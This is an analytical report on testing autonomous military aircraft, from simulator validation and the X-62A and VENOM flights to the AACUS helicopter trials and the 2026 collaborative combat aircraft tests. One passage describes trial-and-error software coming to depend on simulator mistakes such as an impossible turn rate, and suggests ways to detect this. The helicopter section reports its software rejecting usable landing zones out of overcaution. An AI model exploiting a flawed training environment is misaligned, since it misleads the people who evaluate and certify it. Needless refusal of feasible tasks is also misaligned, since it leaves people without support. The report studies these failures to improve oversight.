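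## Testing in simulation and in the first flights

An authority needs evidence before it can grant even the narrowest licence, and the first evidence comes from software that its developers are still rewriting, sometimes every night. The requirements for the aircraft may also be unsettled. The Department of Defense calls testing under these conditions "experimentation" and separates it from certification, in which a team tests the aircraft against requirements. For teams that have no requirements yet, the Department suggests objectives that begin "Explore the …" and lets the criteria for success change as the team learns.

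This is a sensible way to find out what new software can do, but an official can't treat a flight as a passed test if the team decided what counted as success only after flying it.

### From simulation to the cockpit

Developers usually begin with everything simulated, then replace the simulated parts with real ones:

| Stage | What is real | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
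| Pure simulation | At most, the software | How the software behaves in thousands of situations, including ones too dangerous to fly | Anything the simulator's designers omitted or got wrong |
| Real hardware in a simulated world | The aircraft's computers and controls too | Whether commands arrive on time and stay within limits | Vibration, weather and real sensor data |
| Mixed live and virtual tests | An aircraft in flight, with simulated opponents or weapons | How it flies against threats that would be too dangerous or expensive to provide | Whether real opponents and weapons behave like the simulated ones |
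| Surrogate aircraft | The software, in a different aircraft | Whether its decisions still work in real air | How the intended aircraft will handle |
| Flight with a safety pilot | The whole system, and a person who can take over | How the system performs until the pilot takes over | What would have happened without the pilot |

Programmes often combine the later stages, for example by putting a safety pilot in a surrogate aircraft that fights a simulated enemy.

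The main advantage of pure simulation is speed. Running a ten-minute engagement 1,000 times would take about a week in real time, but a simulator can run much faster. The Department warns that some decision software works properly only at normal speed, so speeding up the simulation can make the software behave less realistically.

Surrogate aircraft can be very cheap. The Department describes a progression from simulated physics to small drones and then to fighters such as the X-62A, and says that even a foam hobby aircraft can supply flight data to the software. Engineers already understand a good surrogate well, so when something odd happens they can suspect the new software first. But tests on a surrogate cannot reveal faults specific to the intended aircraft. Flying the YFQ-42A's mission software in an F-16, for example, would not have exposed the autopilot fault that caused the YFQ-42A's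 crash.

### When to believe a simulator

To validate a simulator, engineers compare its predictions with real flights. The Department advises them to compare the spread of the results as well as the average. Suppose an aircraft strays 50 metres from its path on average, both in the simulator and in flight, and would hit something at 80 metres. If the simulated results have a standard deviation of 5 metres, the simulator predicts a collision on about one flight in a billion. If the real standard deviation is 20 metres, the aircraft will collide on about 7 percent of flights. Comparing only the averages would miss this dangerous error. Ten flights would measure the real spread only to within about a quarter of its value, but that would be enough to reveal a difference this large.

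A good match between simulation and flight also applies only to the conditions the team flew. Teams often want a simulator for conditions they cannot fly, such as a missile attack, where its predictions are hardest to check.

Software that learns by trial and error adds another problem, because it keeps whatever behaviour wins, including behaviour that works only because of a mistake in the simulator. In a level turn, an aircraft at speed *v* pulling *n* times its weight changes heading at this rate:

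turn rate = *g*√(*n*² − 1) / *v*

An aircraft flying at 200 metres per second and pulling 7 g turns at about 19.5 degrees a second. If the simulator wrongly allows 7.5 g at that speed, the rate rises to 20.9 degrees a second. Over 20 seconds, the simulated aircraft turns 28 degrees further than the real one would, which could easily decide a dogfight. Human pilots might not notice the error, but software that trains on millions of fights may well come to depend on it.

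Engineers should therefore find out which manoeuvres the software favours and test those early in flight. They can also vary the simulator's physical constants between training runs, so that exploiting any one mistake no longer works reliably. The Department recommends government-owned simulators, to keep evaluation separate from the developer's goals. Using a different simulator for testing also has a technical benefit, because any trick that exploits the training simulator will also work in a test that uses it.

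### Turning a pilot's opinion into a number

Even with a perfect simulator, a team has to decide what result is good enough. Costello looked for a precedent in aircraft handling. The first engineering standards for how an aircraft feels to fly existed by the 1940s, although many people in the 1920s and 1930s had thought it infeasible to write standards for something so subjective.

Test pilots now use the Cooper-Harper scale, which leads them through a series of fairly unambiguous decisions to a rating from 1 to 10:

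| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | The handling is satisfactory |
| 4–6 | The handling is unsatisfactory, but the pilot can still do the task |
| 7–9 | Adequate performance takes the pilot's maximum effort, or control is in doubt |
| 10 | The aircraft is uncontrollable |

The rating is still an opinion, but engineers can relate it to something they can measure, such as how the nose oscillates after a disturbance. A US military specification sets out which kinds of oscillation correspond to each level of handling, so designers can aim for good handling before a pilot has flown the aircraft.

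The Navy adapted the scale for automatic carrier landings. Its pilots rate their confidence in the landing system, which must score 3 or better to be certified. A test team later used the same scale for an autonomous helicopter.

### Costello's sensor-error study

Costello tried to do the same for situational awareness, a pilot's grasp of what is happening around the aircraft and what will happen next. An autonomous aircraft gets this picture from its sensors, so Costello looked for the point at which worsening sensors would make the picture too poor for a sound decision.

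In the scenario, an unarmed surveillance drone called the "Bucket Fighter" supports troops from an orbit over hostile territory. If an enemy aircraft comes within 20 nautical miles, the drone must withdraw, but it can keep working and return later. At 10 nautical miles, it must flee and abandon the mission. If it leaves too early, the troops lose its support, and if it leaves too late, the enemy may shoot it down.

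Costello ran the scenario in AFSIM, a mission simulator that the US Navy and Air Force have used to inform purchasing decisions. The enemy aircraft starts 60 nautical miles away at the drone's altitude and flies straight towards it at 300 knots. The drone combines measurements from its radar and infrared sensor with the target's velocity and earlier positions to produce a single track. Costello measured the position error, the distance between this track and the real enemy aircraft, at 20 and 10 nautical miles.

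Each sensor measures azimuth (the horizontal direction), elevation and range, so there were six errors to vary. Costello set the standard deviation of each to 3, 5 or 7, in degrees for the angles and nautical miles for the ranges. Running every combination took 3⁶, or 729, simulations. A regression then found the straight-line formula that best predicted the position error *y* from the six sensor errors:

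*y* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*₆*x*₆

| Term | Effect on position error at 20 nautical miles | Effect at 10 nautical miles |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −528.3 m | −441.7 m |
| Infrared azimuth, per degree | +57.4 m | +49.7 m |
| Infrared elevation, per degree | +54.1 m | +46.9 m |
| Infrared range, per nautical mile | +4.7 m | −4.6 m |
| Radar azimuth, per degree | +54.6 m | +47.6 m |
| Radar elevation, per degree | +61.4 m | +53.1 m |
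| Radar range, per nautical mile | −10.2 m | −15.6 m |

The formulas account for about 82 percent of the variation at both distances. If all six errors are 5, they predict that the track will be off by about 580 metres at 20 nautical miles and 440 metres at 10.

Next, Costello asked four senior naval officers with long experience of such decisions how much error they would accept. They accepted up to 800 metres at 20 nautical miles and 400 metres at 10, about 2 percent of the distance. At 300 knots the enemy covers 800 metres in about five seconds and 400 in under three, so the officers would accept a decision a few seconds early or late.

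Costello then checked the formulas on 25 new runs with randomly chosen sensor errors. The formulas' predictions were off by an average of 6.2 percent at 20 nautical miles and 9.3 percent at 10. To allow for this, Costello lowered the limits on the predicted error to 727 and 363 metres. "Adequate situational awareness" is now defined numerically as a predicted error below the limit. By this definition, a drone whose six sensor errors are all 5 has adequate awareness to decide when to withdraw but not when to flee.

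The check runs also show how often this rule gives the right answer:

| | At 20 nautical miles | At 10 nautical miles |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the track was good enough for the officers | 22 | 15 |
| Good runs that the rule accepted | 22 | 8 |
| Runs in which the track was not good enough | 3 | 10 |
| Bad runs that the rule accepted | 0 | 0 |

The rule never accepted a bad track, but at 10 nautical miles it rejected nearly half of the good ones. A drone that withdrew whenever the rule rejected a track would often leave the troops unnecessarily.

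The safety margin is less reliable than it appears, because the 10 percent that Costello treats as the worst case comes from the average error. In one of the original 729 runs, the formula predicted an error of 809 metres, but the actual error was 932 metres, 15 percent more. Both figures are over the limit, so the formula would have correctly rejected the track, but an underestimate of that size near the limit would let a bad track pass. One of the two predictions that were off by more than 20 percent in the check runs came from a run with range errors of only 3 and 4 nautical miles, although Costello attributes the largest errors to range errors above 5.

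With perfect sensors, the formulas predict a position error of minus 528 metres at the longer distance, so they can't be used much outside the range of errors tested. They also imply that less accurate radar range measurements improve the track. That may be an accident of the random numbers, because Costello used the same random errors in every run to make the results repeatable. The 729 runs are therefore variations on a single engagement, and different random numbers might have produced different formulas.

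To use the rule in flight, the drone would also need a measure of how inaccurate its sensors had become, which a failing sensor may not provide. Costello presents the study as showing that such a relationship can be found, and says that officials would require flight tests before relying on it. Four officers made the subjective judgment once, when they chose the limits, and an engineer can now check a design against those limits without asking them again.

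### The X-62A and the first dogfights

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, began its Air Combat Evolution programme in 2019 to develop AI that pilots could trust in a dogfight. In August 2020, eight teams entered their software in a simulated tournament, and the winner then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. However, a simulator penalises near-collisions only if someone programs it to, and The Washington Times (2024) reported that the software had not yet been trained to follow the rules that keep pilots safe.

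The programme moved to a real aircraft in December 2022, when AI flew the X-62A on 12 test flights, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. DARPA's software dogfought simulated opponents, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory fought a simulated enemy beyond visual range. Engineers could switch between the two programs in minutes, and could revise a program with data from one flight and fly it again within hours.

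DARPA had planned to fly smaller aircraft first, but skipped that phase and saved a year or more, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The programme manager reported no major issues but "some differences" from the simulated results. The announcement gave no figures for the size of those differences, which an official would need to judge how far to trust the simulator.

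Engineers kept changing the software through 2023. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights, or nearly 5,000 per flight. FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers retrained the AI daily and updated the flight control laws overnight, and the aircraft flew the next morning.

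Under the usual rules for flight software, a programme could not change code this quickly. The X-62A programme could because the aircraft's protection did not depend on the AI. It had a safety trip system and two pilots on board, who could disengage the AI independently. But no version of the AI flew for long, so the flights are better evidence for the teams' development methods than for any one program.

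In September 2023, the X-62A fought a crewed F-16 for the first time. The teams began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved to offensive ones and finally to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second from collision, which left a safety pilot too little time to do much. Safety at that distance depended on the gradual build-up and on the AI following the rules.

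Kohler reported that the pilots never had to take over during the dogfights. This is good evidence that the AI flew safely, though a count of the engagements would make it stronger. The DefenseScoop (2024) report and others noted that the military had not said who won. For certification, the winner matters less than the AI's safety, which people had doubted after the 2020 tournament.

The programme also studied whether pilots trusted the AI. In two-seat jet trainers, researchers used cockpit sensors to record pilots' physical responses while they managed the wider battle and the AI handled the dogfight. These measurements could show whether a pilot trusts the software too much or too little, but only if somebody separately measures how good the software is.

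The dogfights tested only part of a fighter pilot's job. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, points out that testing on the X-62A does not include real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries or missions other than air-to-air combat. A pilot in combat may spend most of an engagement trying to find the enemy.

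### VENOM and combat beyond visual range

The next test program, the Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model (VENOM), comes closer to combat and uses six modified F-16s at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Popular Science's *With VENOM, the Air Force aims to test autonomy on combat F-16s* quotes a squadron commander who wanted one testbed to combine the aircraft with its radar, electronic warfare equipment and weapons. The modification adds an automatic throttle and gives the AI access to the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software.

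King's *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations* describes how the program prepared for flight. Simulations began in 2024 with one-on-one fights and progressed to two-on-two. Engineers could run one scenario 1,000 times, study how the AI's decisions varied and recommend changes to its developers. Next, they planned to check that the AI could communicate with the aircraft's systems, then use an F-16 flight simulator to confirm that no command from the AI could break the aircraft or injure the pilot. Ground tests of a modified jet came last.

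The aircraft began check flights in June 2026, and an AI agent took control in July. A test pilot flew the take-off and the AI flew most of the rest of the flight, according to Svan (2026). The pilot can switch between human and AI control and can start or stop particular algorithms. In AVweb's *F-16s Begin Autonomous Flight Trials For U.S. Air Force VENOM Program*, a squadron commander said that a VENOM aircraft would never fly without a human involved.

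Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reported in September that mock dogfights within visual range had become routine for AI and that combat beyond visual range was next. DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme will use the VENOM jets for this. Shephard's *US pushes AI-controlled F-16s towards multi-aircraft autonomous combat* in August gave a timeframe of 12 to 24 months for expanding from single aircraft to several flying together.

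Testing longer-range combat will rely much more on simulation. A dogfight depends largely on how well the two aircraft turn and accelerate, which engineers can measure in flight. Beyond visual range, the result depends on what each radar detects, how well jamming works and how far a missile can fly. Nobody will fire a live missile at a crewed F-16, so a computer has to calculate which shots would have hit. If two fighters approach head-on at 300 metres per second each, and the computer overestimates the missile's range by 10 kilometres, the AI could fire about 17 seconds too early and still win the test.

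Correcting such a mistake takes data from real aircraft, which *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) describes as scarce, expensive and often classified. The paper says that more of what the software learns in simulation carries over to real aircraft if the simulated aircraft, sensors and weapons are realistic. It also notes that most research on teaching software this kind of combat by trial and error has studied one aircraft against another. With four on each side, there are 28 pairs of aircraft to keep track of instead of one.

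DARPA (2026) quotes its outgoing programme manager, Brigadier General James Valpiani, as saying that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI will perform and how far people can trust it in war.

### What a safety pilot hides

A safety pilot makes early flights possible, but taking over ends the experiment just as it becomes most informative. Costello describes two examples from tests of an autonomous UH-1 helicopter designed to resupply Marines. In December 2017, the helicopter misjudged the height of some trees and flew close to them. In January 2018, it planned a take-off route straight through trees. The pilot took control both times.

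The test team concluded that the helicopter would have crashed in the January event but might have narrowly avoided a crash in the December one. The January event scored 6 on the carrier-landing scale and the December event scored 5, so one point separated a near-certain crash from a possible one.

When a pilot takes over from the software, a team may not know whether the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, so it can report the crash rate as a range. If a pilot takes over on six of a helicopter's 200 flights and none end in a crash, the software alone would have crashed on between 0 and 3 percent of them. Engineers can narrow the range by replaying each of the six flights in a simulator from just before the takeover and letting the software continue, though the simulator has to reproduce whatever went wrong.

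The helicopter's laser scanner detected obstacles quickly, but the software needed several seconds to map them and plan a route around them. The problem was worst when the helicopter turned while hovering, because the trees were initially outside the scanner's view. The fault would never appear in a simulator that paused its clock while the software planned. It would not appear in Costello's drone study either, because none of the six variables was a delay. The team made the helicopter wait before moving off, and the problem did not return.

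The number of takeovers also depends on the pilot. A cautious pilot intervenes early, which makes the software look worse. Waiting longer may make it look better, but risks a serious incident. Teams can reduce this effect by agreeing on takeover criteria before the flight, such as a minimum distance from obstacles.

Pilots also influence the results by choosing when to switch the AI on. If VENOM pilots always fly the take-off, even a perfect record won't show how well the AI takes off. At high altitude over an empty range, a safety pilot can wait to see whether the AI corrects its own mistake. Near the ground the pilot has to act at once, so a team will collect the least evidence of recovery at low altitude, where an aircraft without a pilot has little room to recover.

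## Assessing a whole mission

Most early flight tests cover one manoeuvre, sensor or program at a time, but a squadron needs an aircraft that can complete a mission. In a mission test, all the parts have to work together, among other aircraft and against opponents. Such a test is the nearest equivalent to the months of squadron flying that a commanding officer watches before trusting a pilot.

### How good parts make a bad mission

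The autonomous UH-1 helicopter nearly flew into trees because its route planning lagged several seconds behind its laser scanner. According to Costello, the developer thought this was most likely because it had designed the system for experiments with separate modules rather than for overall performance.

Engineers can easily miss such delays if they give each part its own time limit. Suppose a CCA must fire within 10 seconds of detecting an enemy. Its radar needs 3 seconds to form a track, the data link 2 seconds to send it to a crewed fighter, the pilot 5 seconds to approve the shot, and the CCA 2 seconds to prepare the missile. Every step may be within its limit, but together they take 12 seconds. If the aircraft are closing at 600 metres per second, the enemy gets 1.2 kilometres nearer in those 2 extra seconds.

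Small failure rates also build up. If a mission has ten steps, each step succeeds 95 percent of the time and the failures are independent, the chance of completing all ten is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

To complete 95 percent of its missions, the aircraft would need to succeed about 99.5 percent of the time at each step.

The steps of a real mission are rarely independent, so even this calculation can mislead. A jammer might spoil the radar, the data link and satellite navigation at once. But a pilot who notices a poor radar track can ask another aircraft to look, so one failed step need not end the mission. Testers can't work out these effects by reading separate reports on the radar and the radio.

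### Building a mission test

Suppose two crewed fighters and two CCAs have to clear enemy fighters out of the way of a strike aircraft. The testers start with a scenario that sets each aircraft's starting position and fuel, the weather, and the rules for opening fire. They should also include some events that neither the crews nor the developer knows about in advance, such as a radio failing halfway through, because a developer who knows the whole scenario can tune the software to it.

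The friendly aircraft make the test more realistic but also harder, because the CCAs have to stay clear of them, share radio frequencies with them and tell them apart from the enemy. *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) refers to a report in which Marines said that avoiding collisions between drones and the crewed aircraft they fly with was still a challenge.

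People should fly or direct at least some of the enemy aircraft. If the CCAs always turn left when a missile approaches, a scripted enemy might lose to that move every time, but a good human opponent will notice it after a few runs and wait for them on that side.

Next, the team decides how to measure success. The measures have to describe the mission, and they only mean something in comparison with how the service would otherwise have flown it. Here are some invented results from 20 runs with each formation:

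| | Two crewed fighters | Two crewed fighters and two CCAs | Four crewed fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the strike aircraft reached its target | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| Crewed fighters lost | 12 | 6 | 14 |
| CCAs lost | – | 15 | – |

Adding the CCAs halved the losses of crewed fighters and got four more strikes through, but an engineer who looked only at the 15 lost CCAs might still call them a failure. If the standard is a human pilot, the mixed formation should be compared with four crewed fighters, which got more strikes through but lost more than twice as many crewed aircraft. Before the test, someone has to decide how many failed strikes the service would accept to save one pilot.

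Twenty runs are also too few. Even if the CCAs made no difference, luck would put them at least four strikes ahead roughly one time in eight. Testers can estimate how many runs they need with each formation from the two success rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂:

*n* ≈ 7.84 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The factor 7.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. For success rates of 45 and 65 percent, *n* is about 93, so the team would need 186 runs to compare two of the formations. No air force is likely to fly that many large missions for one comparison, so most of the runs have to be simulated, with a few live ones to check whether the simulation is believable.

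### Scoring the pilot and the machine together

A CCA that performs well by itself can still make its formation worse by taking up too much of the pilot's attention. Suppose each CCA needs a decision from the pilot every 30 seconds during a fight, and each decision takes 6 seconds. Two CCAs would take up 40 percent of the pilot's time, and four would take up 80 percent, leaving 6 seconds in every 30 for flying the fighter and watching for missiles. Trevithick and Altman cite an Air Force general's warning that pilots risk drowning in data when they control these aircraft.

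Testers need to fly the same scenario with different numbers of CCAs, and with ordinary squadron pilots as well as test pilots. A test pilot who has spent months with the software will know when to ignore it, so tests flown only by test pilots may not show how squadron pilots would perform.

Assessing a mission also requires records that separate the pilot's mistakes from the software's. If a collaborative combat aircraft attacks the wrong group of aircraft, it may have misinterpreted a clear order, or the pilot may have given an ambiguous one. The mission score is the same in both cases, but the first calls for new software and the second for better training or a better display. Sometimes the fault lies in how the pilot and software work together, for example if the software needs more precise orders than a pilot can give in a hard turn.

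### The helicopter that met its contract

The UH-1 that had trouble with trees is also the best public example of a system that met its specification and then struggled with its mission. The Office of Naval Research funded its programme, the Autonomous Aerial Cargo/Utility System (AACUS). Aurora Flight Sciences developed its decision-making software, the Tactical Aerial Logistics System (TALOS), to deliver supplies to Marines in the field. The FAA allowed the helicopter to fly only with a qualified aircraft commander on board, and the same test pilot flew every flight.

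Costello examined 21 of these flights, looking only at how the helicopter landed in unprepared zones. Nobody had planned them as developmental and operational tests. Costello later classified six scripted flights at Quantico, Virginia, as developmental and 15 flights at Twentynine Palms, a Marine base in the California desert, as operational.

The developmental flights took place between 11 December 2017 and 24 January 2018. The software had to meet four requirements:

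| | Requirement | How the team tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A clear circle 10 metres in radius, and another 10 metres from there to any obstacle | Put equipment cases at known positions in the zone | Passed on all six flights |
| Slope | Less than about 3 degrees, half the UH-1's real limit | Checked the chosen spot during and after the flight | Passed on all six flights |
| Obstructions | Detect an 18-inch equipment case | Used the same cases | Passed on all six flights |
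| Intruders | Abort the landing and fly an escape route | Drove a golf cart into the zone during the approach | Passed on five flights, not tested on the sixth |

The helicopter made 33 autonomous landings, and no software violation of a requirement forced the safety pilot to abort an approach. Costello had set the pass mark at 25 landings. If the landings were independent trials, 25 successes would rule out failure rates above about 11 percent, and 33 would rule out those above about 9 percent. The flights did not test how the software handled elevation or engine power, which are both on the Navy's landing checklist.

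Costello found four deficiencies but judged none serious enough to keep the helicopter from operational testing. The software stopped searching once it found an acceptable landing spot, even if there was a better one nearby. Its model of the helicopter was inaccurate, so the aircraft left the planned path on one escape route. It could not sense how changing cargo moved the centre of gravity, which may explain why the skids sometimes touched down at different moments. The helicopter's hovering and landing were inconsistent in gusts of 19 knots, though still safe.

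The pass marks did not reflect some important events. On the first flight, the pilot twice took over because the software had chosen a spot too close to a road or to people on the ground. Both spots met the requirements, so neither takeover counted against the software. The two flights with tree incidents also had clean scores, one of them with seven successful landings, because the table covered only landings.

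### What happened in the desert

Marine officers who had seen the demonstrations asked whether the helicopter could resupply real troops. From 29 April to 23 May 2018, it made five preparatory flights at Twentynine Palms and ten in support of a large exercise there. The Marines chose the landing zones, which still had brush on them.

There was no longer a contract to score against, so Costello recorded whether the safety pilot agreed with the software's decisions. The pilot agreed with all of them on 13 of the 15 flights. Costello counts 46 autonomous landings, though the entries for individual flights add up to 47. These were the most informative flights:

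| Date | What happened | Did the pilot agree? |
|---|---|---|
| 29 April | The software found somewhere to land in only two of four zones | Yes, on everything scored |
| 8 May | The helicopter flew its first complete resupply mission for Marines in the field | Yes |
| 14 May | Marines had laid out sandbags to mark the landing point, and the software treated them as an obstruction | Not about the obstruction or the landing spot |
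| 15 May | The helicopter landed itself in a full "brownout", with dust blocking the view of the ground | Yes |
| 22 May | The software could not find a spot among bushes where Marines needed water | Not about the zone's size or obstructions |

The pilot took over on 14 May to land on the dirt runway where the helicopter needed to refuel, and again to deliver the water. Costello's text gives the water delivery a different flight number, but the table's entry for 22 May fits the description. The column for aborted landings includes neither takeover because it counts only landings that the pilot stopped for safety reasons.

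A score sheet can miss overcaution in a machine, as the entry for 29 April shows. The software rejected a zone where the pilot thought the UH-1 could have landed, though landing there would have taken judgment and close work by the crew. The table still records agreement on every point, because most of its questions were about the landing spots the software had selected.

The brownout landing succeeded in conditions that are dangerous for human crews. The test team had feared that the laser scanner would register dust as an obstacle and cause the aircraft to abort safe landings, but the scanner worked.

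Senior naval officers who qualify aircraft commanders reviewed the results and unanimously agreed that the system did not meet their standard. Costello and a committee of flight test experts found it neither effective nor suitable for the landing task and concluded that the Navy would not grant it a flight clearance. The system failed because some deliveries reached the Marines only after a pilot took over, although none of its landing decisions in California would have been unsafe.

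### Why a pilot would have managed

The contract's safety margin caused much of the trouble. Its two 10-metre distances together meant that the nearest obstacle had to be at least 20 metres from the landing point. Costello and Xu's later landing protocol requires a clear circle about one and a half times as wide as the rotor. For a UH-1, that is a radius of about 11 metres, so the contract's circle has more than three times the area.

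That makes an enormous difference in brush. The software treated anything 11 inches high as a large obstacle. If bushes of that size grow at random, with an average of one in every *d* square metres, the chance that a circle of area *A* contains none is:

e^(−*A*/*d*)

With one bush in every 500 square metres, a randomly chosen spot has a 47 percent chance of being clear under the protocol's rule but only an 8 percent chance under the contract's. With twice as many bushes, the chances fall to 22 percent and less than 1 percent. The software could search a landing area about 100 metres across for a better spot, but in thick brush it might not find one. This problem would not have shown up in Quantico's cleared landing zones.

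The software also judged obstacles only by their size, so it rejected landing spots because of tumbleweeds that a pilot would have ignored.

Costello attributes the failures to a lack of judgment, but they include quite different problems. Marking a landing point with sandbags was the Marines' standard procedure, so the contract could have included it. A programmer could have shrunk the safety margin, and Costello suggests adding a cost function, a formula for ranking acceptable spots, so that the software would keep looking for a better one. These are ordinary gaps in a specification, and closing them doesn't require solving the problem of machine judgment.

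However, the developer would have found the gaps only after the mission had failed. A pilot who had never seen sandbags used as a marker might still have guessed their purpose, because somebody had put them exactly where the Marines wanted the helicopter to land. In December 2017 the safety pilot rejected another acceptable landing spot because senior officers were waiting to look at the helicopter and a closer spot would suit them better. The aircraft's sensors could not have detected that reason. Officials can add requirements after each exercise, but they would need to see fewer surprises from one exercise to the next before they trusted the software somewhere new.

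One pilot's opinions are limited evidence, and Aurora built TALOS as a demonstration, not for service. Its difficulty with bushes in 2018 does not show what newer software can recognise. The tests are more useful as a warning about test design, because six clean flights in prepared zones were a poor guide to the next 15.

### Collaborative combat aircraft in 2026

The Air Force tested CCAs one at a time in early 2026 and sent four of them to a large exercise at the end of the year. In February it announced that Collins Aerospace and Shield AI had started semi-autonomous flights with their mission software (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*). General Atomics said that in one test its YFQ-42A accurately followed commands from a person on the ground for more than four hours (Air Force Times, *US Air Force's CCA program advances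 with auto-flying software integration*). The test showed that the software could pass orders to the flight controls, but not whether it could make good decisions on its own.

Operators began working with the aircraft soon afterwards. Shephard Media's *Industry makes strides on CCA programme* (2026) reported that the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit flew several sorties at Edwards Air Force Base in California in early April to practise operating and supporting a CCA away from a normal base. In August, according to Air Force Materiel Command, the service tested portable control equipment in rough field conditions to see how easily people could move it and how quickly suppliers could adapt its software.

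In the first test of a fighter pilot directing one of the new aircraft, an F-22 pilot controlled Anduril's YFQ-44A from the cockpit in October. *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* (Trevithick, 2026) calls this a key milestone because F-22s will be the first fighters to lead CCAs. An F-22 had flown with a surrogate drone in February, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon*. In the October flight, the pilot gave "high-level directives" (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*), so the CCA had to work out some of the details, as a human wingman would.

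Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, reported that by November Shield AI's software, Hivemind, had flown several CCAs in formation and carried out tactics for fighting enemy aircraft beyond visual range. This is much closer to a mission than four hours of following commands. But an aircraft can carry out a tactic correctly and still lose, so a mission assessment would also need results against an opponent free to respond.

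### The missile firings

Both types of CCA have now fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile. The YFQ-44A did so first, on 10 July, according to *Test phase*, an official photograph of the aircraft (Healy, 2026). The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* reports that, before the firing, the team flew with inert missiles to check how the aircraft handled. It then tested the data link between aircraft and weapon in a simulated environment, to make sure that the aircraft carried out the operator's commands precisely.

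General Atomics' YFQ-42A followed in November, and the Air Force announced the test on November 30. The YFQ-42A released its missile from an internal bay, whereas Anduril's aircraft had carried one under the wing, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026).

Both tests used a digital target, which presumably existed only as data that the team supplied to the aircraft and the missile. According to TechNews' *進度扳回一城，Anduril YFQ-44A 成功實彈試射 AIM-120* (2026), General Ken Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, said that the July missile had locked on to its target and tracked it. The service withheld further details for security reasons. These firings are good evidence that a missile can leave each aircraft safely and that the command to fire reaches it. They could not show whether a CCA's own radar would find a real enemy, because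 a digital target does not reflect radar waves.

Each aircraft has one reported live firing, and the two aircraft released their missiles differently, so their results can't simply be added together. At 95 percent confidence, one successful firing rules out only a failure rate above 95 percent. The Air Force's confidence in the next shot must come mostly from the captive flights, the ground tests and its long experience with the missile on other aircraft.

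The U.S. Air Force says CCAs will not use weapons autonomously and only a human operator can decide to release one. In the same announcement, General Dale White, who manages the service's most critical weapons programmes, says the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are compatible if a person approves the shot and the aircraft then handles the remaining steps. How much the person controls depends on how narrow the parameters are, and the announcement does not specify them for the July shot.

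A test of the pilot and software together would also have to include bad recommendations. If the software proposed 50 correct shots and the pilot approved all 50, testers would not know whether the pilot was checking each one. They could add ten incorrect proposals, such as a shot at a friendly aircraft marked as hostile, and count how many the pilot refused.

### Emerald Flag

The latest Emerald Flag is the first large exercise for the Air Force's own CCAs. The 96th Test Wing at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida has run Emerald Flag exercises since 2020, usually to try out new networks and ways of commanding forces. On 3 December the Air Force confirmed that CCAs had left Nevada for the exercise. Trevithick and Altman report that flight trackers showed two YFQ-42As and two YFQ-44As landing at Tyndall Air Force Base, near Eglin.

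The journey itself tested the aircraft. They can't refuel in the air, so the route of about 1,785 miles gives outsiders some idea of their range. The Air Force also needed clearances to fly them outside military airspace. Trevithick and Altman assume that crewed aircraft escorted them.

In September, Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, director of operations for the Experimental Operations Unit, described the plan for the CCAs to join older and newer crewed fighters in an attack on enemy air power. The whole chain of actions involving a CCA would take place live for the first time, though Bartlett expected the CCA part to be small. The unit wanted to know whether the radio and the button for designating a target worked, and whether crews would come to trust the aircraft. The question of trust resembles what a commanding officer learns about a new pilot, but a few flights can only begin to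 answer it.

By 5 December nobody had reported any results. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the Air Force would release "limited details" after the exercise but would not discuss its test plans or desired outcomes beforehand. The Air Force has good reasons to keep tactics and radio links secret, but unless outsiders know the desired outcomes, they cannot tell whether a "successful" exercise met a demanding standard or an easy one.

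For most of the year's tests, the public record likewise gives the dates, the aircraft, the software suppliers and the fact that each event succeeded. It does not include the number of attempts, how often people had to take over, how far a missile passed from its target, or how the formation performed compared with crewed fighters alone. Officials may have all of this in classified reports. The Air Force could probably publish the number of sorties and takeovers without helping an enemy much, and those two figures alone would allow a rough comparison with Costello's account of the helicopter.

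### Ordering the aircraft before the mission tests

The Air Force ordered both CCAs into production on 17 June, before most of these tests:

| 2026 | Event | Time from the production contracts |
|---|---|---|
| February | Announcement of flights with mission software | 4 months before |
| Early April | Experimental Operations Unit exercise, and the crash of a YFQ-42A | 10 weeks before |
| 17 June | Production contracts | – |
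| July | YFQ-44A fires a missile | About 3 weeks after |
| October | F-22 pilot directs a YFQ-44A | 4 months after |
| November | CCAs fly tactics in formation, and a YFQ-42A fires a missile | 5 months after |
| December | Emerald Flag | Nearly 6 months after |

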